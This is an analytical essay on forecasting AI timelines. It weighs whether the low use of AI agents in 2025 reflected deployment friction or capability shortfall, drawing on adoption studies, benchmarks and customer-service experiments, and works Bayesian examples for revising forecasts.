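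The most serious difficulty with the immigrant argument is that it applies only to AI with roughly the full range of a person's abilities. An agent that can do two-thirds of a job is more like an electric motor, because the firm has to redesign the job before it gains much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) quotes a commenter called Rohit, who asks whether AI labour needs to be humanlike at all, or whether firms can find a different workflow for the labour it does provide. Mowshowitz expects firms to build around what models can do, but he notes that this is a poor investment while models improve quickly, because next year's model may make the work unnecessary. Fast progress can therefore delay adoption for a while.

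Slow uptake in 2025 supports Patel's claim that the models were not human-like workers, and the Remote Labor Index showed this more directly. But neither result implies that the models were useless to firms willing to reorganise, or that human-like workers were decades away. Programming supports his view that the adoption lag shrinks once models are capable enough, since many programmers changed how they worked within a year. But their work was already digital and they could test the results themselves, so an insurance office may well take longer.

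Patel's evidence on revenue needs updating. He wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, that firms would pay trillions for AI with the same abilities, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. The gap was three orders of magnitude, because Anthropic and OpenAI were together taking in about $5 billion a quarter, or $20 billion a year, a thousandth of $20 trillion in wages. A year later they took in $27 billion in a quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year, which narrowed the gap to a factor of about 185.

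That is still a large gap, and it would be larger if the revenue figure left out subscriptions that people buy for private use. But revenue understates how much work AI does, because competition drives the price of that work far below a human wage. If an agent does $100 worth of work for $5, the AI company records $5. AI revenue could therefore be modest even if AI had replaced a great deal of human labour, so Patel's inference is safe only while the price per task stays near what a human would be paid for it.

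### Is continual learning the missing ability?

Patel (2025) thinks language models are missing the ability to learn from experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he reports spending more than a hundred hours using them to build tools for his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays, all short tasks made entirely of text, and rated their work five out of ten. He still hired people, because a human editor learns from each episode what he likes, while a model begins every session with the same abilities. He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, sending each one away at her first mistake and giving written notes to the next.

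He thinks this would hold back automation even if companies gathered much more data on office work. If AI progress had stopped in June 2025, he would have expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear. By December he saw further support in AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use browsers or build financial models in Excel. That effort would be wasted if AI models were about to learn such things on the job.

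Patel argues that skills trained in advance won't be enough, using the example of a biologist who tells an AI researcher that her work involves judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replies that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but says it would not be worth building one training process for the way her laboratory prepares slides and another for the next small task. He accepts that training models to use common tools is efficient, because developers do it once for everyone.

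Patel's critics mostly accept that learning on the job is valuable but doubt that its absence is decisive. Mowshowitz thinks that better use of existing tools could solve many of Patel's problems. For example, a user could show the model a set of past edits at the start of each session, or have a coding agent record the reason for a change in the code itself, so that it is available in later sessions. A firm could go further and fine-tune a model on its own past work, then again for a single department, though this makes more sense for a large law firm than for a podcast. Mowshowitz also thinks that Patel underrates what employers spend on people, who often take years to become profitable.

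In reply to Patel, Greenblatt suggests that people learn mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI judges its own work less reliably and needs many more examples, but he regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thought in 2025 that something other than learning usually held agents back. In software, they could not match a person with three hours to work, which he blamed on poor agency and general confusion.

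The evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. Time horizons on software tasks have grown to about a week, so Greenblatt was right that agents had a lot of room to improve without learning on the job. But METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the tasks, so the measure leaves out what an employee gains in her first months. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart for Epoch AI despite having many examples of the house style, which is some evidence against the idea that examples can replace experience. Part of the difficulty is verification, because examples won't help a model that can't recognise that a chart is cluttered.

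Patel's own dates are fairly near. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz would have bet on earlier dates for both. Greenblatt's median date for "things going crazy" was also 2032. In December, Patel expected AI companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expected AGI, by which he meant the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two. He thought that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work.

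### A lag for each kind of AI

The two arguments give different lags because they concern different systems. For AI that needs firms to redesign jobs, electrification is a reasonable starting point. If AI's share of working hours follows the motors' curve from August 2024, it reaches half of all hours in 2047 from a starting share of 3.5%, or in 2061 from 0.5%. If its odds grow three times as fast as the motors' did, because firms can install software without rebuilding a factory, the dates move to 2032 and 2036. Nobody yet has a long enough record of working hours to choose between these speeds, so that measure is worth watching more closely than the number of firms that have tried AI.

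For AI that could replace a remote employee without any redesign, a lag of a few years is more plausible, since employers already know how to hire, supervise and dismiss people. Regulated work would take longer. A forecaster who expects such AI in 2035 might therefore expect wide use in about 2038. One who expects only partial systems by 2035 should use the slower curve without adding another lag of decades, because firms would already have been adapting.

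## Telling deployment friction from capability shortfall

Electric motors worked well for decades before most factories used them. A similar lag can explain low use of agents, but only for work that agents can do, and in 2025 it was often unclear whether they could do it. The number of users doesn't distinguish deployment friction from capability shortfall. Who adopts agents first, when use rises and who gives up are more informative.

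The best evidence comes from controlled tests that give agents access and permission, as the Remote Labor Index does. Such tests are expensive and cover few kinds of work, so forecasters also have to rely on observations of ordinary use. Each observation below has at least one other plausible explanation, so a conclusion needs several that point the same way.

### Seven observations

| Observation | Expected if friction is the cause | Expected if shortfall is the cause | What could mislead |
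|---|---|---|---|
| Use by people who face little friction, such as AI companies' staff, new firms and lone developers | Heavy use, well ahead of large firms | Little use even among them | These people are enthusiasts, and their work may suit agents |
| Use after a new model comes out, with no change in the organisation | Little change | A sudden rise | A new product or a price change at the same time |
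| Results with better tooling and the same model | Large gains | Small gains | Tools that make up for a weakness in the model |
| Fields that take up agents first | Lightly regulated ones | Ones where results are easy to check | Easy checking also makes supervision cheaper |
| Results over time in a firm that keeps the same model | Steady gains as staff and systems adapt | An early plateau | Product updates, and the departure of users who got poor results |
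| Human correction per task | Little, and mostly about access and permission | A lot, and mostly about quality | Users attempt harder tasks as they gain trust |
| Renewals and cancellations | Few people start, but most of them stay | Many people try the agent and leave | Curiosity at launch |

Anthropic sells the same Claude Code to everyone, but Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. A large company has to get the tool through legal review, set up accounts for thousands of developers and pass security and compliance checks. Because the model is equally capable for both groups, the delay comes from friction.

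Amodei has a product to sell, but data from GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, support him. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched projects for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files or changes that an agent had signed. They found traces in 72% of projects begun after late August 2025 and in 26% of older ones. The gap also appears within single companies. At Microsoft, 63% of 52 new projects had agent files, compared with 31% of 934 older ones. At Amazon, 75% of 24 new projects had them, compared with 17% of 415 older ones. A company's lawyers presumably apply the same rules to old and new projects, so the habits and existing code of the older projects must account for much of the difference.

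Agents may also work better on new code, which would be a difference in capability. The 72% is probably too high for new projects in general, because the sample includes only projects with at least 100 saved changes and 5,000 lines of code, and agents make those thresholds easier to reach. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents. But Robbes and colleagues can't detect agents that leave no signature, so they suspect agents wrote more of the code than the traces show.

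A new model can reach existing customers overnight, before any firm has had time to reorganise. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after the company released GPT-5.6. But on 9 July OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on this model and connects to users' apps and files, and Altman repeatedly reset the agents' usage caps. The figures for Codex are a little easier to interpret because it wasn't new. It had five million weekly users at the end of May, six million on 12 July and about eight million by mid-July, though the higher caps could explain part of this rise too. For a better test, a company could upgrade the model in an existing product, change nothing else and track only the customers it already had.

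If a model is capable but poorly connected to the software it uses, better tooling should help a lot. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) reports on a web agent that attempted 176 scenarios in four applications, including an online shop and a banking portal. Its success rate rose from 55% to 93% as the developers added strategies for navigating pages, finding the right buttons and checking results. But they counted a scenario as a success if the agent got at least 80% of the steps right. When they required every step to be right, the full system succeeded 71% of the time.

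Tooling seems to have mattered less for software tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credited Claude Code and Codex with much of the progress of 2025, but it now has a correction because METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. This suggests the models themselves had improved, although a commenter noted that scores on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, vary considerably with the scaffold.

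Whether a tool's gains point to friction or capability shortfall depends partly on what the tool does. A login or a connection to a customer database removes friction. A program that plans the steps, checks the answer and tries again makes up for something the model does badly, so a large gain from it is partly evidence of shortfall.

Regulated work is often hard to check as well, so the most informative fields are those that are regulated but easy to check, or unregulated but hard to check. Banks and drug companies are heavily regulated, but their programmers can test code, and Amodei says these companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology. Marketing needs no licence, but its results are hard to judge. City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* cites Gartner research on marketing technology in which 81% of leaders were piloting or using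 agents and nearly half said the tools fell short of the promised performance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions through its API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Adoption has therefore depended more on how easy the work is to check than on how lightly it is regulated, which is evidence of a capability shortfall. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because agents are also easier to supervise when their work is easy to check, which reduces deployment friction. Anthropic's count also overstates software's share, since one programming task can involve many small edits.

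A firm could observe gains over time most cleanly by using the same version of a model for a year and recording how much work it got out of it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code come fairly close to this. The longest stretches of unattended work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth even though Anthropic released new models during that period. If it had depended on ability alone, it should have come in jumps. Users also let the agent act without approving each step more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% for those with 750 sessions behind them.

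Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its data are some of the best evidence of friction in coding, but the product was also improving daily, and people who reach 750 sessions are mostly those for whom the agent worked. The typical stretch of work stayed at around 45 seconds.

Inside Anthropic, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A forecaster can learn more from the reasons for interventions than from their number. In a sample of 500,000 occasions when Claude Code stopped, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time and for approval 11% of the time, both signs of deployment friction. When people interrupted it, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context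 or corrections. This category mixes friction with capability shortfall, because a correction follows a mistake by the agent, while missing context may be something that nobody had written down. Another limitation is that Claude itself classified the reasons. Any firm could improve on this by logging each intervention and asking whether a competent new employee with the same access would have needed it.

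The clearest sign of a capability shortfall in 2025 was that people tried agents and then stopped using them. The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* reports that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million weekly users around its launch in July, about 11% of the people paying for ChatGPT, and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 agent revenue, to $1.4 billion. The users who left had already found and tried the product, so the effort of getting started doesn't explain why they left.

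A person with knowledge of ChatGPT Agent told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also reports problems with speed, reliability and security. Not knowing what to use an agent for is deployment friction, and curiosity inflates most products' launch figures. But most people have chores to do, and an agent that did them well would probably have kept more than a quarter of its users.

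### Coding

Coding agents grew especially fast around the turn of 2026. Willison said at a programming conference that "the real news from November was that the coding agents got good" (sahilds1, *Link*, 2026). By 12 February, Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that this was only nine months after the product's release, meaning its general release in May 2025. Weekly users had also doubled since the start of January, so revenue per user had hardly changed and most of the growth came from new users.

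Firms can't have reorganised much in six weeks, so the jump suggests that a capability shortfall had been holding many programmers back. But Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code together in November, and some people presumably tried the tools during the holidays. METR found that the choice of scaffold made no significant difference, which points to the model as the cause. However, METR tested how often agents finish tasks, not how pleasant the tools are to use, which may matter a lot to new users.

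*Agentic Much?* (2026), the earlier study by Robbes and colleagues, found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of about 128,000 GitHub projects by 21 February 2026. It reports that most of this adoption happened between March and October 2025, before the late-2025 releases that supposedly made agents good. When the researchers repeated the measurement in early April, the range for the older projects had risen to 26% to 33%, a gain of about four percentage points in six weeks, or 0.7 points a week. Even if no project had used an agent before March 2025, the average up to February would have been only 0.4 to 0.6 points a week. The late-2025 releases therefore probably sped up adoption that was already well under way.

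Both studies count a project that tried an agent once the same as one that uses it every day, so they could miss a large change in how heavily people used agents. Use was certainly heavier in new projects. Agents had signed more than a fifth of the changes in 42% of those with agent files, compared with 20% of the older projects.

Integrating a coding agent takes little work, which partly explains the speed. A project can give agents their instructions in a text file. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such a file in 26% of 22,854 popular, active projects in October 2026, and in 60% of the 89 most popular. Patel suggested to Amodei that coding had advanced quickly because the codebase serves as an external memory, and he doubted many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that an agent can read the codebase at the start of a task and so learn what a new engineer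 would take months to pick up.

People may also adopt a tool that doesn't help them. Patel cited METR's early-2025 experiment, in which developers felt faster but were slower, and asked why there had been no visible surge of new software. Amodei answered that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by about 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, which had been too small to notice. Amodei is an interested party, but his estimate fits a jump in use once the benefit became noticeable. Since then, capability shortfall has probably limited the length and difficulty of the tasks that programmers hand over, while friction has limited how quickly large firms and old projects start using the tools.

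### Booking and form-filling on the web

Most people face little organisational friction when they book a table or order groceries for themselves, so a good agent for such chores should have spread quickly. Instead, ChatGPT agent lost most of its users. Amodei conceded in the same interview that weak computer use was one of the things "actually blocking deployment". Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he thought reliability still had to improve.

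By 2026 agents were also running into obstacles that had little to do with their skill. *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks on live websites. It attributes eight failed runs to walls that block automated visitors, seven to the agent stopping before the final submission and five to trouble with logging in or signing up. Counting walls and logins as friction gives 13 failures out of 20. But in the paper's example of login trouble, the agent entered an email address on the grocery site Instacart and never went on to the checkout, which looks like a failure to finish. If all five login failures were like that, capability shortfall would account for 12 of the 20. Settling the question would require reading the record of each run.

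*WebFovea* (2026) reports on a more accurate agent, though its tasks mostly involved finding information. Across all its runs, the agent answered about 55 of 100 questions correctly at least once. Sixteen questions required sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach, and 13 had reference answers that were out of date or used a different definition. Only about seven failures were clearly due to the agent's skill or decisions, and another six involved obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Excluding the 29 questions with unreachable sites or faulty reference answers raises the success rate from 55% to about 77%. A user's success rate would be lower, because the researchers counted the best result from several runs and a user would normally get one.

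Sites that block automated visitors create friction that more capable models won't necessarily remove. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that sites such as Amazon now sometimes block visitors they suspect of being automated, and predicts that such restrictions will increase as agents become common. It also argues that nobody should expect agents to get around these checks, for both ethical and practical reasons. Someone has to persuade the site's owner to let agents in, or build an official connection, and that can take years however good the agents are. In 2025, capability shortfall was probably enough to keep most people from using web agents. Friction became a larger part of the explanation in 2026, as agents got better at using the sites that let them in.

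### Customer service

Customer service looks easier to automate than most office work, because firms already have written procedures and records of past cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data on 647 workers and 680,676 chats from a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba sorted incoming chats into standardised problems, which its agent could attempt, and everything else. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised the agent on the standardised chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 handled all their chats without it.

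Alibaba had already dealt with much of the usual deployment friction. It owned the platform, had turned its procedures into decision trees, and had built an interface that let a worker take over from the agent. Yet fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the agent. This is evidence of a large capability shortfall, at least for the agents of 2024, although Alibaba may also have been cautious about what it let the agent try.

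Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within a week, but their ratings of the chats that the agent could attempt fell substantially. If problems were solved about as often as before, the lower ratings must partly reflect something else, such as slow or clumsy conversations or a dislike of dealing with AI. Only 17% of chats received a rating, so unhappy customers may also have been more likely to respond.

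The experiment also shows that process design can make an agent look worse. Service quality held up when the system called in a worker because the agent was stuck on a technical problem. When the system called one in because the customer had become frustrated, the worker wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and the result was worse. Workers who took over on their own initiative did better, apparently because they stepped in earlier. Alibaba paid workers by volume for the kind of chats the agent could attempt, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. This may have given workers less reason to help an angry customer, and Alibaba could change the pay scheme without changing the model.

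*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) describes a more recent Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders. Only 21% said their organisation had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. That is an average cut of about 3.5% across all the organisations surveyed, unweighted by size. Hiring freezes were more common, at 45%, so the effect on jobs may grow.

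Firms that cut staff and then rehired are the most informative. In the same survey, 7% of leaders said their organisation had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, about a third of the firms that did have already taken some people back. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports a similar share from other studies, which also count firms that only regretted the cuts. The firms that rehired had permission, a budget and a strong incentive to make AI work, so a reversal suggests that it couldn't handle the volume or complexity of the cases. A Gartner analyst blames the reversals on firms cutting staff because of what they expected AI to do, not what it had been shown to do. Firms may also rehire because demand has grown, and some may have blamed AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

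Some deployments have succeeded. City AM quotes Benioff as saying in 2025 that Salesforce had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because of agents, which the company also sells. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal once had to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now types a request. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the new tools cut the time per case by 64%. Much of that gain must come from integration, because issuing a discount code was never difficult for the adviser or for a language model. In customer service, then, deployment friction still hides some savings from agents that assist people, while capability shortfall better explains why so few agents have replaced them.

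### Why the two causes do not separate cleanly

A simple calculation shows how friction and shortfall combine. Suppose a task takes a worker *H* minutes by hand. An agent does it correctly with probability *p*, checking the result takes *c* minutes, and the worker does the task herself if the agent fails. Setting up the agent takes *S* minutes, spread over *N* tasks. The average time saved per task is

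*pH* − *c* − *S*/*N*

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the agent's work takes 15 minutes, and ten hours of setup are spread over 50 such tasks, or 12 minutes each. The agent has to succeed at least 45% of the time to be worth using. At 40%, it wastes three minutes per task. A new model that raises the success rate to 50% would save three minutes per task, but so would a better connection that halves the setup time while the success rate stays at 40%. Either change could produce the same increase in use, and an observer who saw only one of them would reasonably give it all the credit.

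| Agent's success rate | Time saved per task with no setup cost | Time saved per task with ten hours of setup | Reason for low use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3 minutes | −15 minutes | Shortfall, because easier setup would not help |
| 40% | 9 minutes | −3 minutes | Friction, though a better model would also solve it |
| 50% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | None, if people notice a gain this small |
| 90% | 39 minutes | 27 minutes | Friction of some other kind, such as rules or distrust |

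In practice, deployment friction also depends on capability. A more capable agent often needs less setup because it can use the same screens people do, without a custom connection, and can handle untidy records. In *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on long shopping and booking tasks, partly because it kept going when a page was broken or redirected it, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tended to reach the right site and then stall. People also spend less time checking a reliable agent, and security departments are more willing to give it access.

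Some friction therefore disappears when the model improves, so a forecaster who adds a fixed adoption lag to the date of a capability may count that friction twice. But even a very able agent would have to wait for a site owner's permission or a change in the law. Amodei gives examples of both kinds of friction when he describes changing security permissions and rewriting an old program that checks software before release. He says the model can do the rewriting once somebody tells it to.

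### Common errors

A failed pilot doesn't prove that agents can't do the work. According to City AM, 62% of firms in a 2025 McKinsey survey were experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% were scaling them up in any one business function. Deloitte found that many organisations lacked the well-kept data and the governance that agents need to work reliably. About 6% of firms were getting meaningful returns from AI, and these had redesigned their strategies around it. Their success shows that AI could do some of the work, although they may have had easier work to automate. A pilot also tests only the model it used, so a firm that gave up on a coding agent in the summer of 2025 learned little about the agents on sale by the following spring.

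The opposite error is to treat a benchmark score as proof that an agent is ready to deploy. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists a reported success rate of 89% for the agent Browser Use on a set of web tasks, but Browser Use's developers had removed 55 tasks as "impossible". Counting those 55 as failures would lower the rate to about 81%. Removing impossible tasks is a fair way to compare models, but the agent still won't help customers who need those tasks done.

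Comparing benchmarks with actual use can also make people seem to be underusing a model when they aren't. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest unattended stretches in Claude Code were about 45 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, because a time horizon counts human working time, and an agent could do several hours of human work in 45 minutes.

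A forecaster can blame any disappointment on friction. Patel complained to Amodei that when a model can't do something, people say "it's a diffusion issue". Amodei's version of this argument is testable, because he says that start-ups should be months ahead of large firms and that everyone in the industry would know if AI already matched a "country of geniuses". Friction would be a poor explanation if small firms with no legal department still weren't using agents for their accounts or travel a year after the agents had supposedly become capable. Anyone who relies on friction as an explanation should say in advance which users they expect to adopt first, and how soon.

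The argument from shortfall can become just as hard to refute. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' failure to earn trillions showed that his earlier definition of AGI had been too narrow, and that he expected to reach the same conclusion again by 2030. He is right that people have repeatedly underestimated what jobs require. But if low revenue always means that some ability is missing, it can never be evidence of friction. He also needs to name a test of ability that would count even if revenue stayed low, such as his own example of whether an AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish.

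## Turning the evidence into a revised forecast

Two people can agree that missing ability explains most of the low use of general agents in 2025 and still revise their forecasts by very different amounts. By Bayes' rule, the size of each person's revision depends on how probable they already thought that outcome was under each arrival date they considered. The probabilities in the example below are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

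### A worked example with three arrival dates

At the start of 2025, a forecaster estimates when AI will become a general remote worker, able to do nearly any job a person could do from a computer about as well as a competent employee. She puts a 25% chance on this happening by 2030, 45% on 2031–2040, and 30% on a later date or never.

By the end of the year, people have made little use of general-purpose agents. She thinks this had a probability of 0.60 if the remote worker is coming by 2030, 0.85 if it is coming in the 2030s and 0.95 if it is coming later. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observation, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

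P(date | observation) = P(observation | date) × P(date) / total of these products over all dates

The three products are 0.150, 0.383 and 0.285, which total 0.818. The chance of arrival by 2030 is now 0.150/0.818, or about 18%.

Coding agents also improved at or above their earlier trend that year. She gives this a probability of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.25 under the three dates, because fast progress in one demanding field is more likely if the remote worker is close. The same calculation raises the probability of the first date to about 30%.

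| | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Probability of little general-agent use | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Forecast after that observation | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| Probability of coding on or above trend | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Forecast after both observations | 30% | 49% | 20% |

A sceptic starts from the same forecast but thinks that if a remote worker were coming by 2030, people would have widely used clumsy early versions in 2025. He therefore gives low use a probability of only 0.20 if one arrives by 2030, and keeps every other number the same. His estimate of the chance of arrival by 2030 falls to about 7% after the first observation and rises to about 13% after the second.

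The two forecasters differ only on the first of the nine numbers, yet one ends above the starting 25% and the other at about half of it. The break-even value for that number is 0.46, so anyone who sets it higher and accepts the rest of the table should come out of 2025 with a slightly shorter timeline.

The first forecaster revised her forecast only a little because she thought low use was likely whichever date was right. By her numbers, low use was about 1.5 times as probable under the two later dates, taken together, as under the early one. By the sceptic's, it was about 4.5 times as probable. These likelihood ratios determine the revision, however disappointing the year felt.

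### How friction and shortfall enter the calculation

The disputed number combines two judgements that a forecaster can make separately. Let *c* be the probability, for a given arrival date, that the general agents of 2025 were already good enough to be worth using. Let *f* be the probability that friction would have kept use low even so. If the agents were not good enough, assume that use was bound to be low. Then

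P(little use | date) = 1 − *c*(1 − *f*)

Suppose *f* is 0.2. The first forecaster's 0.60 then implies that *c* is 0.50 for arrival by 2030, and her other two figures imply values of about 0.19 and 0.06. The sceptic's 0.20 implies that *c* is 1, so he has to be certain that if a remote worker arrives by 2030, useful general agents would have existed by the end of 2025. Even if he thinks friction never holds anything back, *c* has to be 0.80.

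That is hard to defend, because the longest software tasks that agents could do grew from an hour to a work week in under two years, so agents that fail at chores in 2025 could plausibly be doing office work by 2029. Many sceptics make the better argument that agents lack some ability, such as continual learning, that will take a long time to develop. This is a reason to start with a forecast below 25%, but it does not make low use of agents in 2025 any more surprising if the ability does arrive in time.

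The forecast depends on why people used agents so little in 2025. If the forecaster learns from controlled tests that the agents were not good enough, her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 25% to 16%, before she counts the coding evidence. If she learns that they were good enough and only friction kept people from using them, it rises to 55%, because capable general agents in 2025 would be much more likely if arrival were coming early. Low use on its own gives 18%, close to the 16% figure, because her assumptions make it about 94% likely that agents with low use were not good enough.

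People who blame friction often conclude that 2025 should leave a forecast unchanged. That follows only if they mean that firms would almost certainly have been slow whatever the agents could do. With *f* at 0.9 to represent this, low use lowers the forecast only from 25% to 24%, so the forecaster has to look at tests.

### Counting the same evidence twice

ChatGPT agent lost most of its users, OpenAI halved its forecast of agent revenue, and many corporate pilots stalled, but weak agents could have caused all three. A forecaster who applied the full set of factors (0.60, 0.85 and 0.95) three times, once for each story, would cut the chance of arrival by 2030 from 25% to about 9%. Applying the set once, for the shared cause, gives 18%. Good news about coding can be overcounted in the same way, because longer time horizons, rising revenue from Claude Code and more traces of agents on GitHub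 are largely one development.

The starting forecast can also already include the evidence. Someone who has followed the news for two years and first writes down a probability in late 2026 should not then update it on the events of 2025.

A less obvious error can creep into the second step of the worked example. Strictly, the forecaster needs the probability that coding would stay on trend given the arrival date *and* given that general agents did poorly. The same language models power both kinds of agent, so the two outcomes are related. Suppose that in any world where people used general agents widely, coding would have been on trend with probability 0.8. The probability for the worlds with little use is then

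(P(coding on trend) − 0.8 × P(wide use)) / P(little use)

For the first forecaster, the 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.40)/0.60, or 0.63. The other two figures fall to 0.39 and 0.22, and her final answer rises from 30% to 31%. For the sceptic, the 0.70 becomes (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.80)/0.20, or 0.30, and his final answer drops from 13% to 7%. He expected an early remote worker to come with both strong coding and widely used general agents, so seeing only the first does little to convince him.

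A forecaster can avoid this mistake more easily by estimating, for each possible arrival date, the probability of seeing strong coding agents and neglected general agents together.

### Adding a lag to the capability date

The example so far concerns only when AI will be able to do the work. A milestone such as 5% economic growth needs a second step:

economic date = capability date + deployment lag

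Friction lengthens the lag between the capability date and the economic date but doesn't change the capability date. A shortfall delays the capability date and therefore the economic date. The dates below are again illustrative.

| | Capability date | Lag | Economic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 2035 | 3 years | 2038 |
| More friction than expected | 2035 | 5 years | 2040 |
| Larger shortfall than expected | 2037 | 3 years | 2040 |

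The last two rows imply the same timing for economic change, but the capability date is later in only one of them, which matters to someone preparing for automated research. If the forecast uses distributions instead of single dates, the safest method is to draw a capability date and a lag at random many times and add each pair, because the medians of lopsided distributions generally don't add up to the median of the sum.

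People may disagree more about the first term than the second. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the researchers' employer or publisher. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests the groups disagree mainly about capability. However, unemployment is a rough stand-in for lag, and the difference in what people expected for their own work partly reflects how many of the staff do jobs that suit AI.

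Confusing the date when AI becomes able to do a job with the date when it actually does the job leads to bad bets. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and about even odds that it will be doing half of such jobs within ten years of that point. A reader replied that the forecaster should therefore bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But the chance that both happen on the forecast's schedule is only about 12.5% (0.25 × 0.5), and even then very little might change in the first two years.

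A constant lag is itself doubtful, since some kinds of friction ease as agents improve. Let *L* be the number of years adoption would take if agents stopped improving on the day they could first do the work, and suppose that their improvement speeds up adoption at a continuous rate *g*. The actual lag is then

*T* = ln(1 + *gL*) / *g*

With *g* at 0.25 a year, a lag of 10 years shrinks to 5.0 and a lag of 20 years shrinks to 7.2. A forecaster who finds that friction is twice as bad as she thought should then delay the economic date by about two years, rather than the ten that a constant lag would imply.

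A survey taken halfway through the five years will also make the remaining wait for adoption seem longer than it is, because firms will have got through only about a third of the friction by then.

In this version, a shortfall delays the economic date more if it reflects slower progress in general. Suppose the capability date slips from 2035 to 2037 and *g* falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A 10-year lag then shrinks only to 6.1 years, and the economic date slips from 2040 to 2043. Delays that depend on a court or a legislature don't shrink at all, so the forecaster should add them separately.

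### Dating the Automated Coder from three anchors

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed method to date its Automated Coder milestone. Its model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The hard part is estimating how much effective compute the milestone needs. The project originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more anchors for this estimate in August, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue.

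The time horizon has serious weaknesses as an anchor. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the assumption used can greatly change the forecast date. The horizon's main advantage over uplift is that it is easier to measure, but Kinniment and colleagues reported in METR's November update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

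The project gives uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 measures the help itself. The simplest version of the method assumes that this excess grows exponentially. If *u* is uplift now, *U* the uplift at the milestone and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

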